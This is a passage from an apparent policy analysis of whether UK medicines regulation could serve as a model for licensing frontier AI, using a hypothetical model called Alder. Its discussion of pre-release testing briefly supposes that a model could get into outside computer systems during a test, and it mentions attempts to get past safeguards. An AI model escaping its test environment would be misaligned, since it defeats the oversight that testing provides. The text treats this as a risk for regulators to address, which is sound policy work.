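This kind of reliance would be hard to reproduce for frontier AI. It works for medicines because foreign regulators write a full assessment before approving one, and because the company wants British sales enough to share that assessment with the MHRA. US agencies examined new AI models in 2026 but did not license them, so AISI had no approval to recognise, though it might learn something from their findings.

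### Medical devices

The MHRA does not approve medical devices before they go on sale. For most devices that carry significant risk, from contact lenses to hip replacements, the manufacturer goes to an approved body, a private organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices. The approved body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the technical evidence and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put a UKCA mark on the product and sell it. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, such as ordinary bandages, usually declare themselves that their products meet the rules.

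The manufacturer chooses the approved body and pays its fees. Approved bodies compete for this business, so one with a reputation for strictness could lose customers. The MHRA's main safeguard is that it audits approved bodies and can restrict or withdraw their designation. But its staff do not normally examine the evidence for a particular device before patients receive it, and some devices, such as pelvic mesh, later caused serious harm.

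The agency has more direct powers at other stages. A manufacturer that wants to test an unmarked device on patients must submit the study to the MHRA, which has 60 days to assess it. The agency also acts against products already on sale, and removed more than 176,000 non-compliant devices from the market in 2025–26, according to its results report.

Many devices never go through a British approved body, because Great Britain also accepts the European CE mark. The MHRA plans to make that recognition indefinite by April 2027, subject to consultation, and to issue new rules for devices entering the market, according to its published growth commitments. Makers would avoid paying for two certificates, and patients would keep access to European products. But British approved bodies would be commercially weaker, and the safety of many devices would depend on supervision in other countries.

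Software can also be a medical device. The MHRA gathered views from 760 people and organisations for a national commission on AI in healthcare. One of the main findings was that existing regulation is poorly suited to products whose behaviour varies between settings.

A British AI agency could adopt the approved body system and license private laboratories to test models. That would ease the shortage of testers in government, but developers would choose and pay the laboratories that test their models.

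### The first COVID-19 vaccine

In the ordinary procedure, a company finishes its trials and submits a complete dossier before assessors begin. In a rolling review, assessors start on the early parts of the dossier while the trials are still under way. The MHRA used this method in 2020 for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Assessors examined the laboratory and manufacturing data in batches, so they had only the last part left to study when the main trial produced its result.

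Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of their COVID-19 vaccine enrolled about 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. On 18 November 2020 the companies announced that 170 participants had developed COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. Because the groups were similar in size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. On 2 December the UK announced that it had become the first country to authorise the vaccine on the basis of a large trial.

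Much of the time saved came from overlapping stages that normally run one after another, but some evidence was still missing. Half the participants had been followed for about two months or less after their second dose, which was too short to show how long protection lasted or to detect slow-developing side effects. A trial of that size could also miss a side effect affecting one person in 100,000, and the companies had excluded pregnant women. The vaccine's temporary authorisation partly reflected these gaps.

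On 8 December, the first day of vaccination, two NHS workers with a history of serious allergies had severe reactions. The MHRA warned people with similar histories not to take the vaccine, and narrowed the warning at the end of the month after reviewing more evidence. The trial had excluded people who had reacted severely to vaccines before, so it provided little evidence about this group.

Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said at the time that British regulators had not examined the data as carefully as American ones, then apologised. The United States authorised the vaccine nine days after the UK's announcement, and the European Union followed ten days later. Tallon cited to the Lords committee an estimate that 450,000 lives had been saved in England alone. That number is plausible for vaccination over a longer period, but a lead of a few weeks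 cannot account for it.

The MHRA's *Guidance note on new assessment routes in a no deal scenario*, since withdrawn, had set out a plan to offer rolling review as a standing route. Rolling review is faster but takes more of assessors' time. They have to study each batch of data as it arrives, including data on products that later fail, and in 2020 other companies' applications had to wait.

### The backlogs of 2022–23

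In evidence to the Lords, Tallon gave three causes for what followed. After Brexit, the MHRA lost the help of the European regulators with whom it had shared assessments. The pandemic took up staff time while other applications piled up. Then the government cut the agency's budget, and its workforce fell to a low of about 1,075 people before recovering to about 1,600 by 2026.

Tallon had an interest in blaming events before his arrival, but outside observers described similar pressures. The Oxford Vaccine Group's *Britain's Covid research led the world* listed the MHRA's reduced capacity and its heavier workload after Brexit and the pandemic among the reasons for a decline in British clinical trials, along with problems elsewhere in the trials system. In August 2023, *UK MHRA facing clinical trial application backlog as agency transitions out of EMA* (Moran 2023) reported a backlog of trial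 applications.

In *Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency* (2024), the health minister Andrew Stephenson said the agency had begun publishing monthly figures on trial applications in March 2023. The Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that the agency had brought in experienced specialists on fixed-term contracts to train its newly recruited assessors. The agency also began to sort trials by risk, so that assessors spent less time on simpler ones. Licensing took longer to recover. The MHRA reported that it had processed all licence applications on time since 1 September 2024 and had cleared every backlog by March 2025. Tallon put the time taken on clinical trials at 41 days in 2026, down from 91.

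### Performance in 2025–26

In 2025-2026, the MHRA approved 921 medicinal products and assessed all clinical trial and national licence applications within their target times, according to its annual report (summarised in Al-Faruque, 2026, *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*).

The 2026 results report gives a comparable figure of 859 approvals for 2024–25, so approvals rose by 62. The agency's figure of more than 2,000 licences for 2024–25 must be a count of something else. Approvals of new medicines fell over the same period, from 54 to 39. A year's count depends mostly on what companies submit, so these changes are weak evidence about the agency's performance.

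Later monthly data show how close to the limits the agency works. The table gives the MHRA figures for September 2026.

| Application | Limit (days) | Median time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial, first assessment | 30 | 29 |
| National licence, established medicine | 210 | 200 |
| National licence, new active substance | 210 | 86 |
| International recognition, route A | 60 | 60 |
| International recognition, route B | 110 | 109 |
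| Major variation | 90 | 62 |
| Vaccine batch | 43 | 2 |

For several services, the typical applicant waits almost as long as the rules allow. Assessors may be managing their queues to meet the deadline, which is sensible for an agency with rising volumes but leaves little slack if staff leave or applications surge. For new active substances, the median was 162 days between April and June, according to the MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026), though this figure varies widely because there are so few of them. In the same quarter, at least one clinical trial application took 70 days, when the limit is 30, and the trials software developed a fault that the agency fixed in July.

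For most services, the MHRA aims to complete 95% of work on time, so it can meet a target while some applicants wait too long. Over 2025–26 as a whole it met seven of its eight main targets, and it reached all eight only by March 2026. A comparison in the August report shows 98% for national licences in an earlier period, but the labels don't make clear whether that period was the full year or one quarter. In July 2026 the agency lowered its target for scientific advice from 95% to 90%.

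These figures all come from the agency, and outside checks on them are limited. The National Audit Office's opinion on the agency's accounts covers whether they are accurate and whether the money was spent as Parliament intended, but not how quickly the agency handled applications. Government internal auditors gave their highest rating, "substantial", to the team that checks licence applications into the agency's database, which gives some assurance about the records behind the figures. But in spring 2026, faults in the agency's reporting software produced incorrect data, and staff had to work around the faults by hand.

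According to the MHRA, a study of the risk-based system introduced in 2023, published in the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*, found that the agency had reviewed 99% of trial applications within the statutory time. Peer review adds some scrutiny, but the timings can only have come from the agency's records. Companies know how long they waited, and their trade associations praised the agency's progress in 2026, but they did so in the agency's own results report. The agency also publishes lists of the licences it grants, so anyone could check its annual total of approvals, but that would not show how long each company had waited.

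## What medicines-style approval would require for a frontier model

Suppose Parliament made it illegal to supply a frontier model in the UK without a licence, and a testing agency assessed applications as the MHRA does for medicines. Suppose also that an American company applied to release Alder, a new general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and works unsupervised for hours. Customers would use Alder over the internet, while the model stayed on the company's computers. No British law requires such an application today, so the medicines procedure is the best guide to what it would contain.

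### Alder's application

In place of a medicine's laboratory and trial results, Alder's dossier might contain:

- a description of the training data, the computing power and the security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces (anyone who copies them can run the model);
- the company's tests of dangerous capabilities, such as planning a cyber attack or helping to make a biological weapon;
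- the results of attempts to get past the model's safeguards;
- evidence about whether Alder follows instructions, and whether people can stop it when it does not;
- a plan for release, including who would get access, how the company would look for misuse and how it would shut the model down.

Leading developers should have much of this material already. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, most of them promised to test models before release and to be open with governments about how they manage risks. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to make those promises enforceable. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that applicants submit risk plans that match the same commitments, including procedures for shutting a system down.

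The agency would also have to know exactly what it was licensing. Under regulation 58, a medicine's composition must match the description in the application. Part of that check is easy for Alder, because officials can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and see whether the company later changes them. But Alder's behaviour also depends on the company's standing instructions, the filters around the model, the tools it can use and how long it may work on a problem. A licence that covered only the weights would leave the company free to change all of these.

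### What the agency would test itself

The MHRA's assessors depend on the company's own trials, but officials could run Alder themselves, thousands of times, without risk to any volunteer. AISI already does this with the models that developers share. If the company claimed that Alder refuses to help with cyber attacks, testers could spend weeks trying to get that help. They would also need a version without safeguards, to find out what the model could do for a thief who removed them or a skilful user who got around them. The Act would have to require the company to supply this version.

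Such tests may still be a poor guide to ordinary use. MHRA officials ran into this problem with seven medical AI products in the second phase of the AI Airlock, from April 2025 to March 2026. According to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), real-world performance can be hard to reproduce in controlled settings, and people may check a system's output less carefully as they come to trust it. Seven products are a small sample, but each had a medical job that officials could test it against, which Alder would not have.

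Rare failures are harder still to find. If testers make *n* independent attempts and see no harmful result, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/*n*. The chance of *n* clean attempts at a failure rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean attempts, testers could therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000. If Alder then handled 10 million similar requests a day, as many as 3,000 could still go wrong each day. The true number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests, and an attacker would look for requests that the testers missed.

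Medicines regulators have the same problem. They accept that trials will miss the rarest side effects, and rely on reports from doctors and patients after approval. That is tolerable when a side effect harms a few people before someone notices it, but it would not be if the first report about Alder concerned an epidemic.

For the worst harms, testers mostly look for capabilities, asking whether Alder can carry out the difficult steps of an attack. A model that can usually do so will show it within a modest number of attempts, provided the testers know how to draw the ability out. A positive result is strong evidence of danger, but a negative result is weaker evidence of safety, since the testers may not have tried the right method. The agency would therefore have better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one.

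### The standard for the decision

An MHRA assessor judges a medicine against its stated use. At the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, Lord Winston illustrated the difficulty with software by describing to Lawrence Tallon a program that detects prostate cancer well but does not work at all for breast cancer. Tallon answered that it was crucial to be clear about the product's intended use and to check its performance against that use, both at approval and afterwards.

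When another member asked about doctors using ChatGPT, Tallon said the regulator would have to ensure that OpenAI did not market it for medical purposes. So a company can keep a general model outside medical regulation by making no medical claims for it, however doctors use it.

Alder's maker would sell it for almost any use, so the agency could not test whether it works for its purpose. The agency could drop that test without much loss, because customers can judge for themselves whether a model writes good software. It would then assess only what serious harm Alder could cause or help someone to cause. Testers can define those harms one by one, as AISI does now, so approval would still be possible without a stated use, though it would cover less.

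The narrower approval would give little guidance on whether a particular school or hospital should use Alder. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough. A hospital also has to ask whether its staff are using the system safely for a particular purpose. Existing regulators would still have to deal with those questions.

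Weighing benefits against risks is a more serious problem. The patient who suffers a medicine's side effects also gets its benefit, but much of the danger from Alder falls on people who aren't using it, such as the customers of a bank that criminals attack with its help. An assessor therefore has no defined group, like a medicine's patients, whose gains and losses can be compared.

The agency could try to weigh the gains to the whole economy against the danger to the whole population. Tallon wants regulators of medical AI to do something similar, counting the harm from withholding a useful technology as well as the harm from approving it. But an official who weighed economic growth against a small chance of mass casualties would be making a political choice.

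A limit on risk alone would be easier to apply, and could take several forms. ControlAI would forbid developing or releasing a system unless the developer could make a robust safety case, a structured argument from evidence, about its dangerous capabilities. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would forbid developers to impose "intolerable risks on society". The agency could also compare Alder with models already on sale and refuse it only if it materially increased the risk.

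Comparing a new model with an existing one is the easiest option to carry out, because testers can run the same tests on both. But each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. The agency would also need a fixed limit on how dangerous a model can be, which Parliament or ministers would have to set.

### Harm before approval, and copies that cannot be recalled

Requiring approval before sale would not prevent the damage Alder could do before its maker applied. An employee could misuse the model, a thief could steal it, or it could get into outside computer systems during a test.

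Medicines law has an earlier checkpoint, the authorisation of trials, and ControlAI's proposed training licence would work similarly. Developers would need it before using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train a model. A British training licence could cover work at Google DeepMind in London but not the training of Alder, which took place in America, just as the MHRA cannot stop an American drug trial.

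For a foreign model, the agency could require the company to disclose in its application any incidents during training and testing. Inspectors could ask to compare the disclosure with the company's logs, as MHRA inspectors do at trial sites. The agency could then judge how careful the company had been, but only after the danger had passed or the harm had happened.

Withdrawing Alder after approval could be quicker than recalling a medicine. Tablets sit in warehouses, pharmacies and bathroom cabinets, but Alder runs on its maker's computers, so the company can cut off access for everyone at once. Ritchie recounts that in 2026 the US government used this kind of control to block people outside America from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release.

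None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download them and keep a copy, so a later order to withdraw the model would work only on people willing to obey it. Users could also remove the safeguards the agency had tested. Alder's licence should therefore cover only access through the company's servers. Publishing the weights would need a separate application and a stricter standard, because the agency could not correct a mistake. Even then, a British refusal would not stop people in the UK from downloading weights the company had published abroad.

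### Conditions and updates

If Alder passed, the agency might attach conditions such as these:

- for the first two months, the company supplies Alder only to named customers who have agreed to report problems;
- the company monitors use for signs of serious misuse and reports incidents to the agency;
- it keeps the ability to shut off a user, a feature or the whole model;
- it gives officials continued access for further tests;
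- the licence expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

The company would soon want to change the product. The agency could sort these changes the way the MHRA sorts variations to a medicine, perhaps as follows.

| Change to Alder | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Faster computers, same weights and settings | No application |
| New filters or standing instructions | Minor variation, with repeat tests of the safeguards |
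| Web access, new tools or longer unsupervised work | Major variation, with repeat tests of the capabilities affected |
| Further training of the same model | Major variation, with all the dangerous-capability tests |
| A new model trained from scratch | New application |
| Publication of the weights | Separate application |

The sorting would be hard to police. A company chooses its own version numbers, and a small amount of further training can add an important ability. In the Airlock, MHRA officials concluded that the behaviour of products built on large language models can shift significantly without any deliberate change to the design. The agency would need to run a standard set of tests periodically and treat a marked change in the results as a variation, whether or not the company had reported one.

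ControlAI proposes a lighter rule for companies that build applications on a licensed model. They would need an application licence, but would get it automatically if they had not significantly upgraded the model's capabilities. This would spare thousands of small firms a full assessment, but someone would still have to check that there was no significant upgrade.

### The timetable

Anthropic released four models in the summer of 2026. The table shows when the MHRA's standard 210-day review would have ended if the company had applied on each release date and the review had not been paused for questions.

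| Model | Release date | Days since previous release | Day 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – | 5 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | 19 February 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 30 March 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 20 April 2027 |

All four releases fell within 105 days, half the time the MHRA allows for assessing one new medicine. By the deadline for a decision on Fable 5, Anthropic would have had three newer models waiting. If it had also taken all the time the rules allow for answering questions, the decision could have come as late as October 2027.

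Treating the later models as variations would not have solved the problem, because the 90-day limit for a major variation is longer than the gaps between releases. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. Working at the MHRA's recent speed would not have solved it either. At its September median of 86 days for a new active substance, the decision on Fable 5 would have come on 3 September, two days after the release of Fable 5.1.

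These dates overstate the likely delay. A company facing a licensing rule would apply before its planned release, and the agency could start its tests while the company finished its own, as the MHRA did with the first Covid-19 vaccine. The MHRA also spends much of the 210 days on questions about factories and patients that have no equivalent for software.

A 30-day limit, like the MHRA's for minor variations, would better suit the pace of model releases. The agency would have decided on Fable 5 and Opus 5 well before each one's successor appeared. But it would also have had to test other developers' models at the same time, including the two that OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 5.5. AISI's technical staff is far smaller than the MHRA's workforce, so it might manage a fixed set of tests in 30 days, but probably not a long investigation of every model.

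### Leverage over foreign companies

The MHRA's power over a drug company depends on the agency's control of access to the British market. Wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals will not normally handle an unlicensed medicine, so a company that ignores a refusal has almost nobody to sell to.

Even so, the MHRA has to consider whether companies will seek approval in Britain at all. Tallon told the Lords that when national rules diverge, companies "prioritise the larger markets and deprioritise the smaller markets", and that the UK comes well behind the United States and the European Union. His policy is to match foreign requirements wherever possible and to differ only for a reason. In June 2026 he announced that the MHRA and the US medicines regulator would each open a liaison office inside the other.

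An AI agency would start from a weaker position than the MHRA because it would have no US licence to match. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies may leave the UK market if Britain demands something they do not already do, and think the EU, with its larger market, is more likely than Britain to influence how companies behave elsewhere.

If the agency refused approval, Alder's maker could keep the model out of Britain, and British firms would lose a tool that their foreign competitors had. Or it could ignore the refusal and keep serving British users over the internet. Banks and NHS trusts would probably stop buying, and the government could fine any British subsidiary. But a company with no staff or property in the UK would have less to fear, and individuals could disguise their location to get round a block.

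Refusing approval would protect the public better against some harms than others. Ritchie gives the example of a model that users can easily draw into sexual conversations with children. Britain can protect its own children by keeping such a model out, whatever the United States decides. Keeping out a model that helps someone abroad start a pandemic would protect the public less, because the virus would still reach Britain.

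Some people conclude from this that Britain should accept every model, so that it at least has the best tools for finding a cure. Ritchie replies that making a dangerous virus is much easier than stopping one, so access to the model might help little and could also equip attackers in Britain. This is a good reason not to count on the model as a defence, but it does not show that a British refusal would make an attack from abroad less likely.

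Ritchie also argues that a regulator would give Britain more bargaining power, and cites the American block on Fable, when the British government had "no say, no recourse". A licensing power would not have helped then, or in the September dispute over testing, because it cannot make Washington allow a model into Britain. How much it would help in negotiations with a company would depend on how much the company wanted British customers, which is hard to know until the regulator has refused a licence.

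### The MHRA's plans for AI that changes

The MHRA is dealing with a smaller version of these problems in medical AI. Tallon told the Lords that regulators had built their system on four assumptions: development takes many years, entering the market costs a great deal, a product stays the same after approval, and most products treat fairly common diseases. He expects AI to change all four.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body without statutory powers. The commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Of the 44 recommendations, 23 cover regulation over a product's whole life, 11 cover sharing responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and others,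 and 10 cover trust and transparency, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, in the commission's published findings, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the framework restricted innovation. People who answer a call for evidence tend to have strong views, so these shares may not match opinion in the health service as a whole.

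Three of the recommendations deal directly with products that change:

- **Staged authorisation.** The MHRA would first allow a new AI product into use under close supervision and tight limits, much as learner drivers in Britain must display L-plates. The manufacturer would gather evidence in real use and then apply for fuller approval.
- **Predetermined change control plans.** The manufacturer would agree in advance which changes it may make and how it will control them. A change outside the plan would send the product back to the regulator.
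- **Continuous monitoring.** Manufacturers and regulators would follow a product's performance throughout its working life, and would not rely on one approval at the start.

According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. This has not yet changed any law, and the commitments vary in strength. The MHRA promised draft guidance on change plans by December 2026 and a consultation on which software counts as a medical device by spring 2027. It promised only to explore the options for staged authorisation. The commission had also suggested fines, and the government agreed that the MHRA should explore further enforcement powers.

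On the same day, the agency invited applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock, on themes taken from the recommendations. The Department of Health and Social Care is giving the programme £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA. The second phase had 51 applicants for its seven places.

Tallon told the Lords that he wants the MHRA to license medical AI itself, a job that approved bodies now do. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that the government's Health Bill would allow ministers to create a licensing regime in which the MHRA could assess devices, including AI, directly. Later regulations would set out the details. The commission's scheme therefore offers ideas for a frontier AI agency, but there is no record yet of how they work in practice.

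### Which of these ideas would suit general models

Continuous monitoring would transfer most easily. Alder's maker already handles every request on its own computers, so it could watch for misuse and changes in performance from the first day. Drug companies can't observe how patients take their tablets in the same way. The agency would have to decide what the company may read and keep, since people enter private information into general models. Monitoring would not work for models with published weights, which anyone can run without the developer's knowledge.

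Staged authorisation would suit Alder too, and companies already do something similar. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, it chose which businesses could use the model first. Ritchie objects that a regulator answerable to Parliament should have made that choice. Under staged authorisation, the agency could approve the list of early users and decide what evidence would justify a wider release.

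The arrangement would be looser than in medicine. The commission's version relies on hospitals that can show they are ready to manage the product and gather evidence about it. Alder's early users might be banks, software firms and universities, which have little in common and may never have reported harm to a regulator.

Change plans would carry over only in part. Tallon described them as limiting how far an approved product may change while still serving its intended use. Alder has no such use, so its plan could instead let the company update the model as long as its scores on cyber and biological tests stayed below an agreed level and its safeguards held up at least as well as before. That would cover routine updates but not a new generation of model, because developers cannot reliably predict what further training will add.

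The MHRA has promised to explore voluntary "master files" for general-purpose models, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), and this may be more useful to a frontier agency than any of the proposals above. In medicines, an ingredient supplier can file confidential technical details with the regulator, and drug companies that buy the ingredient refer to that file in their own applications. Alder's maker could do the same for firms that build medical products on Alder. If the frontier agency held the file, it could share its test results with the MHRA and other regulators, so none of them would need to examine the model from scratch. As long as the scheme stayed voluntary, a developer that saw no advantage in filing could decline.

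The commission's plan to regulate the medical functions of multi-purpose products would help the MHRA, but it would not regulate the underlying model. At an earlier meeting, the commissioners also considered systems that might match human health professionals in many fields. They agreed that regulators should start preparing for them, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*.

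### Licences or principles

ControlAI proposes the most ambitious licensing scheme. Besides the training and application licences, it would require a compute licence for large data centres, whose operators would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A new board could order a model to be shut down. The scheme is attractive because a developer would have to satisfy officials before it created a danger, and could not gain by withholding a model from testers.

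The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a related conclusion by studying the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Safe before sale* (2023), it argued that developers should have to prove that their general-purpose models are safe, and that regulators should examine a model at several points in its life.

Parts of ControlAI's scheme would be hard to enforce as written. It bans AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, which, read literally, could include a coding assistant that a company's programmers use to build their next model. It also bans systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, but there is no agreed test for this. The threshold for a training licence would also need frequent revision.

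Ritchie and colleagues prefer flexible principles. Their regime would apply to the largest models, perhaps those trained with ten times the computing power of ControlAI's threshold, and they accept that their own threshold would have to change. Companies would have to avoid intolerable risks, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the firms that build on their models. The law would let companies decide how to meet these duties, and a regulator with enforcement powers would act against those that failed.

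The three researchers compare AI to medicines to answer the claim that governments should regulate only the uses of AI. Drug companies must show that a medicine is sufficiently safe before selling it, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not sell it on. The comparison supports rules for developers as well as users, but the researchers do not recommend that officials approve each model. They fear that strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk worldwide.

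The choice would determine what happens to Alder when the evidence is unclear. Under a licence, the company could not release the model until the agency was satisfied, so British users would go without it if the agency was slow or cautious. Under principles, the company could release Alder once it believed it had met its duties, and the public could be harmed if the company was wrong. Unclear cases would probably be common, since tests can reveal a danger more easily than they can rule one out.

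The two positions have moved closer together since 2025. Ritchie now wants pre-release testing to be mandatory because he thinks AI systems have become powerful enough to need regulation in their own right. He also doubts that voluntary testing will last. If AISI tells a company about a new danger, the company may find it harder to defend a later negligence claim, so it has a reason not to ask for testing.

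An Act could require the company to submit Alder 30 days before release and let the agency block the release only if the tests found a serious danger. That would resemble the notification route the MHRA has promised for low-risk clinical trials. But a frontier model is not a low-risk product, and Alder would go on sale even if the testers had not finished.

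## How fees pay for the agency, and whether they could pay for AI testing

Officials would have to test Alder whether it needed a licence or only 30 days' notice. Taxpayers pay for AISI's testing now, but the MHRA charges the companies it regulates for most of its work, and a government short of money might want to copy that.

### Where the money comes from

The MHRA's *Public Pack* (2026) for its July board meeting contains a budget for 2026–27. The figures are plans, not audited accounts, and the table covers only running costs.

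| Source | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trading income | 123.4 | 53% |
| Service fees | 50.4 | 22% |
| Service fees for devices | 8.8 | 4% |
| Grants | 11.0 | 5% |
| National Institute for Health and Care Research | 4.0 | 2% |
| Department of Health and Social Care | 33.1 | 14% |
| Total | 230.8 | 100% |

Trading income comes mostly from the fees companies pay for applications, including those for new licences, changes to existing licences, and checks on labels and leaflets. It also includes sales of biological standards, the reference samples that laboratories use to calibrate their tests. The accounts don't list inspection income separately, but the standard fee for inspecting a factory or trial site is £5,251.

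Service fees appear to be mainly annual charges on companies that hold licences. In its August consultation on statutory fees, the MHRA (2026) listed the charge as £11,627 a year for a new active substance and £2,908 for a standard prescription medicine. These charges make the agency's income steadier because they bring in money even in a year when few companies apply for anything new.

The two research lines add up to £15 million, or 6.5% of the total. Part of the institute's £4 million supports the agency's database of anonymised GP records.

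The three fee lines add up to 79% of running costs, which fits the agency's statement that it gets around 80% of its income from statutory fees. But the MHRA has a separate capital budget for buildings, equipment and computer systems, and the government pays for all of it. In 2026–27 that budget is £46.2 million, of which the health department provides £42.3 million. With capital included, fees provide about two-thirds of the agency's funding and the department about 27%.

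The department's contribution has grown mostly through capital funding. In 2024–25 it gave the agency £64 million, according to the MHRA's annual report. Of that, £30.5 million was capital and £33.5 million was for running costs. The running costs were made up of £12.5 million for scientific work, £12.9 million in other one-off grants, and £8.1 million for the core work of regulating devices. The running-cost total was almost the same as in the 2026–27 budget.

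Medicines regulation had no equivalent of the £8.1 million grant for devices. If the grant is still about that size, taxpayers pay nearly as much for devices regulation as manufacturers pay in service fees. Device companies also pay other charges, such as £32,016 for the agency to assess a study of a high-risk implant, so the public share is probably somewhat under half. That is still far higher than the public share for medicines.

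Part of the reason is that approved bodies, not the MHRA, certify most devices and collect the fees for doing so. The MHRA is left with supervision and safety monitoring, which no manufacturer applies for. In April 2026 it introduced an annual surveillance fee of £300 for each category of device a company sells. It had planned to recover the full cost from 2027–28, but now proposes to charge £511 and keep a government subsidy of £8.45 million for 2027–28 and 2028–29, to reduce the effect on small manufacturers.

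### How the agency sets a fee

Under the Treasury's rules in *Managing Public Money*, a public body that charges for a service should normally recover its full cost and make no profit. For a single service the calculation is:

unit fee = (direct cost + share of overheads) ÷ expected volume

Direct cost is mainly the time of the staff doing the work, priced by grade. Overheads include finance, management and computer systems. For the fees that took effect in 2025, the MHRA divided its overheads according to staff costs, using records of how employees spent their time. Services that took more of assessors' time were therefore also allocated more of the overheads.

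A company applying for a full national licence for a new medicine pays £124,194. To see how the formula could produce that fee, suppose that the agency expects 50 such applications a year. Staff make up about 60% of its budgeted costs, so suppose that the same is true of this service and treat everything else as overhead. Direct cost would then be £3.73 million and overheads £2.48 million:

(£3.73 million + £2.48 million) ÷ 50 = about £124,200

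The 50 applications and the 60% split are illustrative, but the calculation shows how much the agency's finances depend on forecasting the number of applications accurately. If only 40 companies applied and the agency kept the same staff, it would collect £4.97 million and fall £1.24 million short of its costs. To break even, it would have to charge each company about £155,000, which is 25% more for the same assessment.

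The MHRA can't raise a fee as soon as it stops covering the cost of the work. Fees are set in regulations, so ministers have to consult and then put any change through Parliament. The 2026 consultation opened on 17 August, for fees that would start on 1 April 2027. Until then, the agency's budget or the taxpayer has to cover any shortfall.

The fee is lower where a foreign regulator has already done much of the work. A major application through Recognition A, the 60-day route, costs £24,688, about a fifth of the full national fee. The 110-day route costs £83,580. If many companies switched from the national procedure to the 60-day route, the MHRA would have less work but would lose about four-fifths of the fee on each of those applications, and it would still need experts for the hard cases.

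### The end of the trading fund

Until 31 March 2022 the MHRA was a trading fund as well as an executive agency. The Government Trading Funds Act 1973 lets ministers set up a part of government as a trading fund if it can cover its costs from what it earns. The Medicines Control Agency, the MHRA's predecessor for medicines, became a trading fund in 1993.

The Act requires a trading fund to cover its costs "taking one year with another", so it can keep a surplus from a good year as a reserve and spend it in a bad one. It can also borrow with the Treasury's agreement. This suits an organisation that may receive 60 applications one year and 40 the next.

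The MHRA stopped being a trading fund in 2022. The main reason appears to have been that national statisticians had classified it as part of central government, whereas trading funds normally count as public corporations. Since the change, its income and spending have been part of the health department's budget, which has annual limits.

The finance report in the July 2026 board papers forecast a £2.3 million surplus on capital and told managers to carry out their spending plans as quickly as possible, to reduce the risk of an underspend. A body with its own reserves would have had less reason to hurry. The agency had also planned to spend £3.3 million more on running costs than its funding allowed, under a line called "running hot", presumably because it expected delays to some projects.

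### Brexit and the job cuts

National regulators do much of the European Medicines Agency's assessment work and receive a share of its fees. The MHRA was one of the busiest of these regulators, but it lost the work and the income when the UK left the EU.

Ministers raised the MHRA's blood fees in 2010–11, its medicines fees in 2016–17 and its devices fees in 2017–18. They then kept fees unchanged to give industry certainty during Brexit and to let the agency concentrate on Covid-19, according to the Department of Health (Northern Ireland), which consulted jointly with the MHRA on the next increase. By 2022 the MHRA acknowledged that its fees did not fully cover its costs.

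The agency reorganised and cut jobs in 2021 and 2022. Press reports put the planned reduction at around a fifth of the workforce or more. Managers were planning the cuts while the agency was still a trading fund, so that status did not prevent them. The agency still had to monitor every medicine already on the market, and the backlogs that followed took until 2025 to clear. Its staff numbers have since recovered.

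The recovery relied on higher fees. The MHRA (2022) proposed to raise all its statutory fees by 10%, to raise 61 of them further because they were well below cost, and to introduce 22 new ones. It planned to make these changes in April 2023. It then proposed to raise every fee by a further 8.85% in April 2025 to cover pay until 2027. That figure was half of the 4.5% civil service pay award for 2023–24, plus an assumed 2.2% for each of the next three years.

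According to the MHRA's *Fees Consultation Devices Government Response* (2025), the agency now intends to update its fees every two years. This should prevent another long freeze. Small regular increases are also easier for companies to plan for than a large one after six years.

The agency closed 2025–26 in surplus, as Manufacturing Chemist's *MHRA report shows agency met targets and closed year in financial surplus* reported. In November 2025 trading income was running about 5% above forecast, according to the board's minutes. But the agency had decided to close a digital technology programme and was working out with advisers and the department how to account for the cost.

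The agency is supposed to charge what its work costs, so a surplus is awkward. One year's surplus does not prove that the fees are too high, because the agency sets them in advance and cannot know how many applications will arrive. But companies could fairly object if surpluses continued while fees rose.

### The 2026 fee proposals

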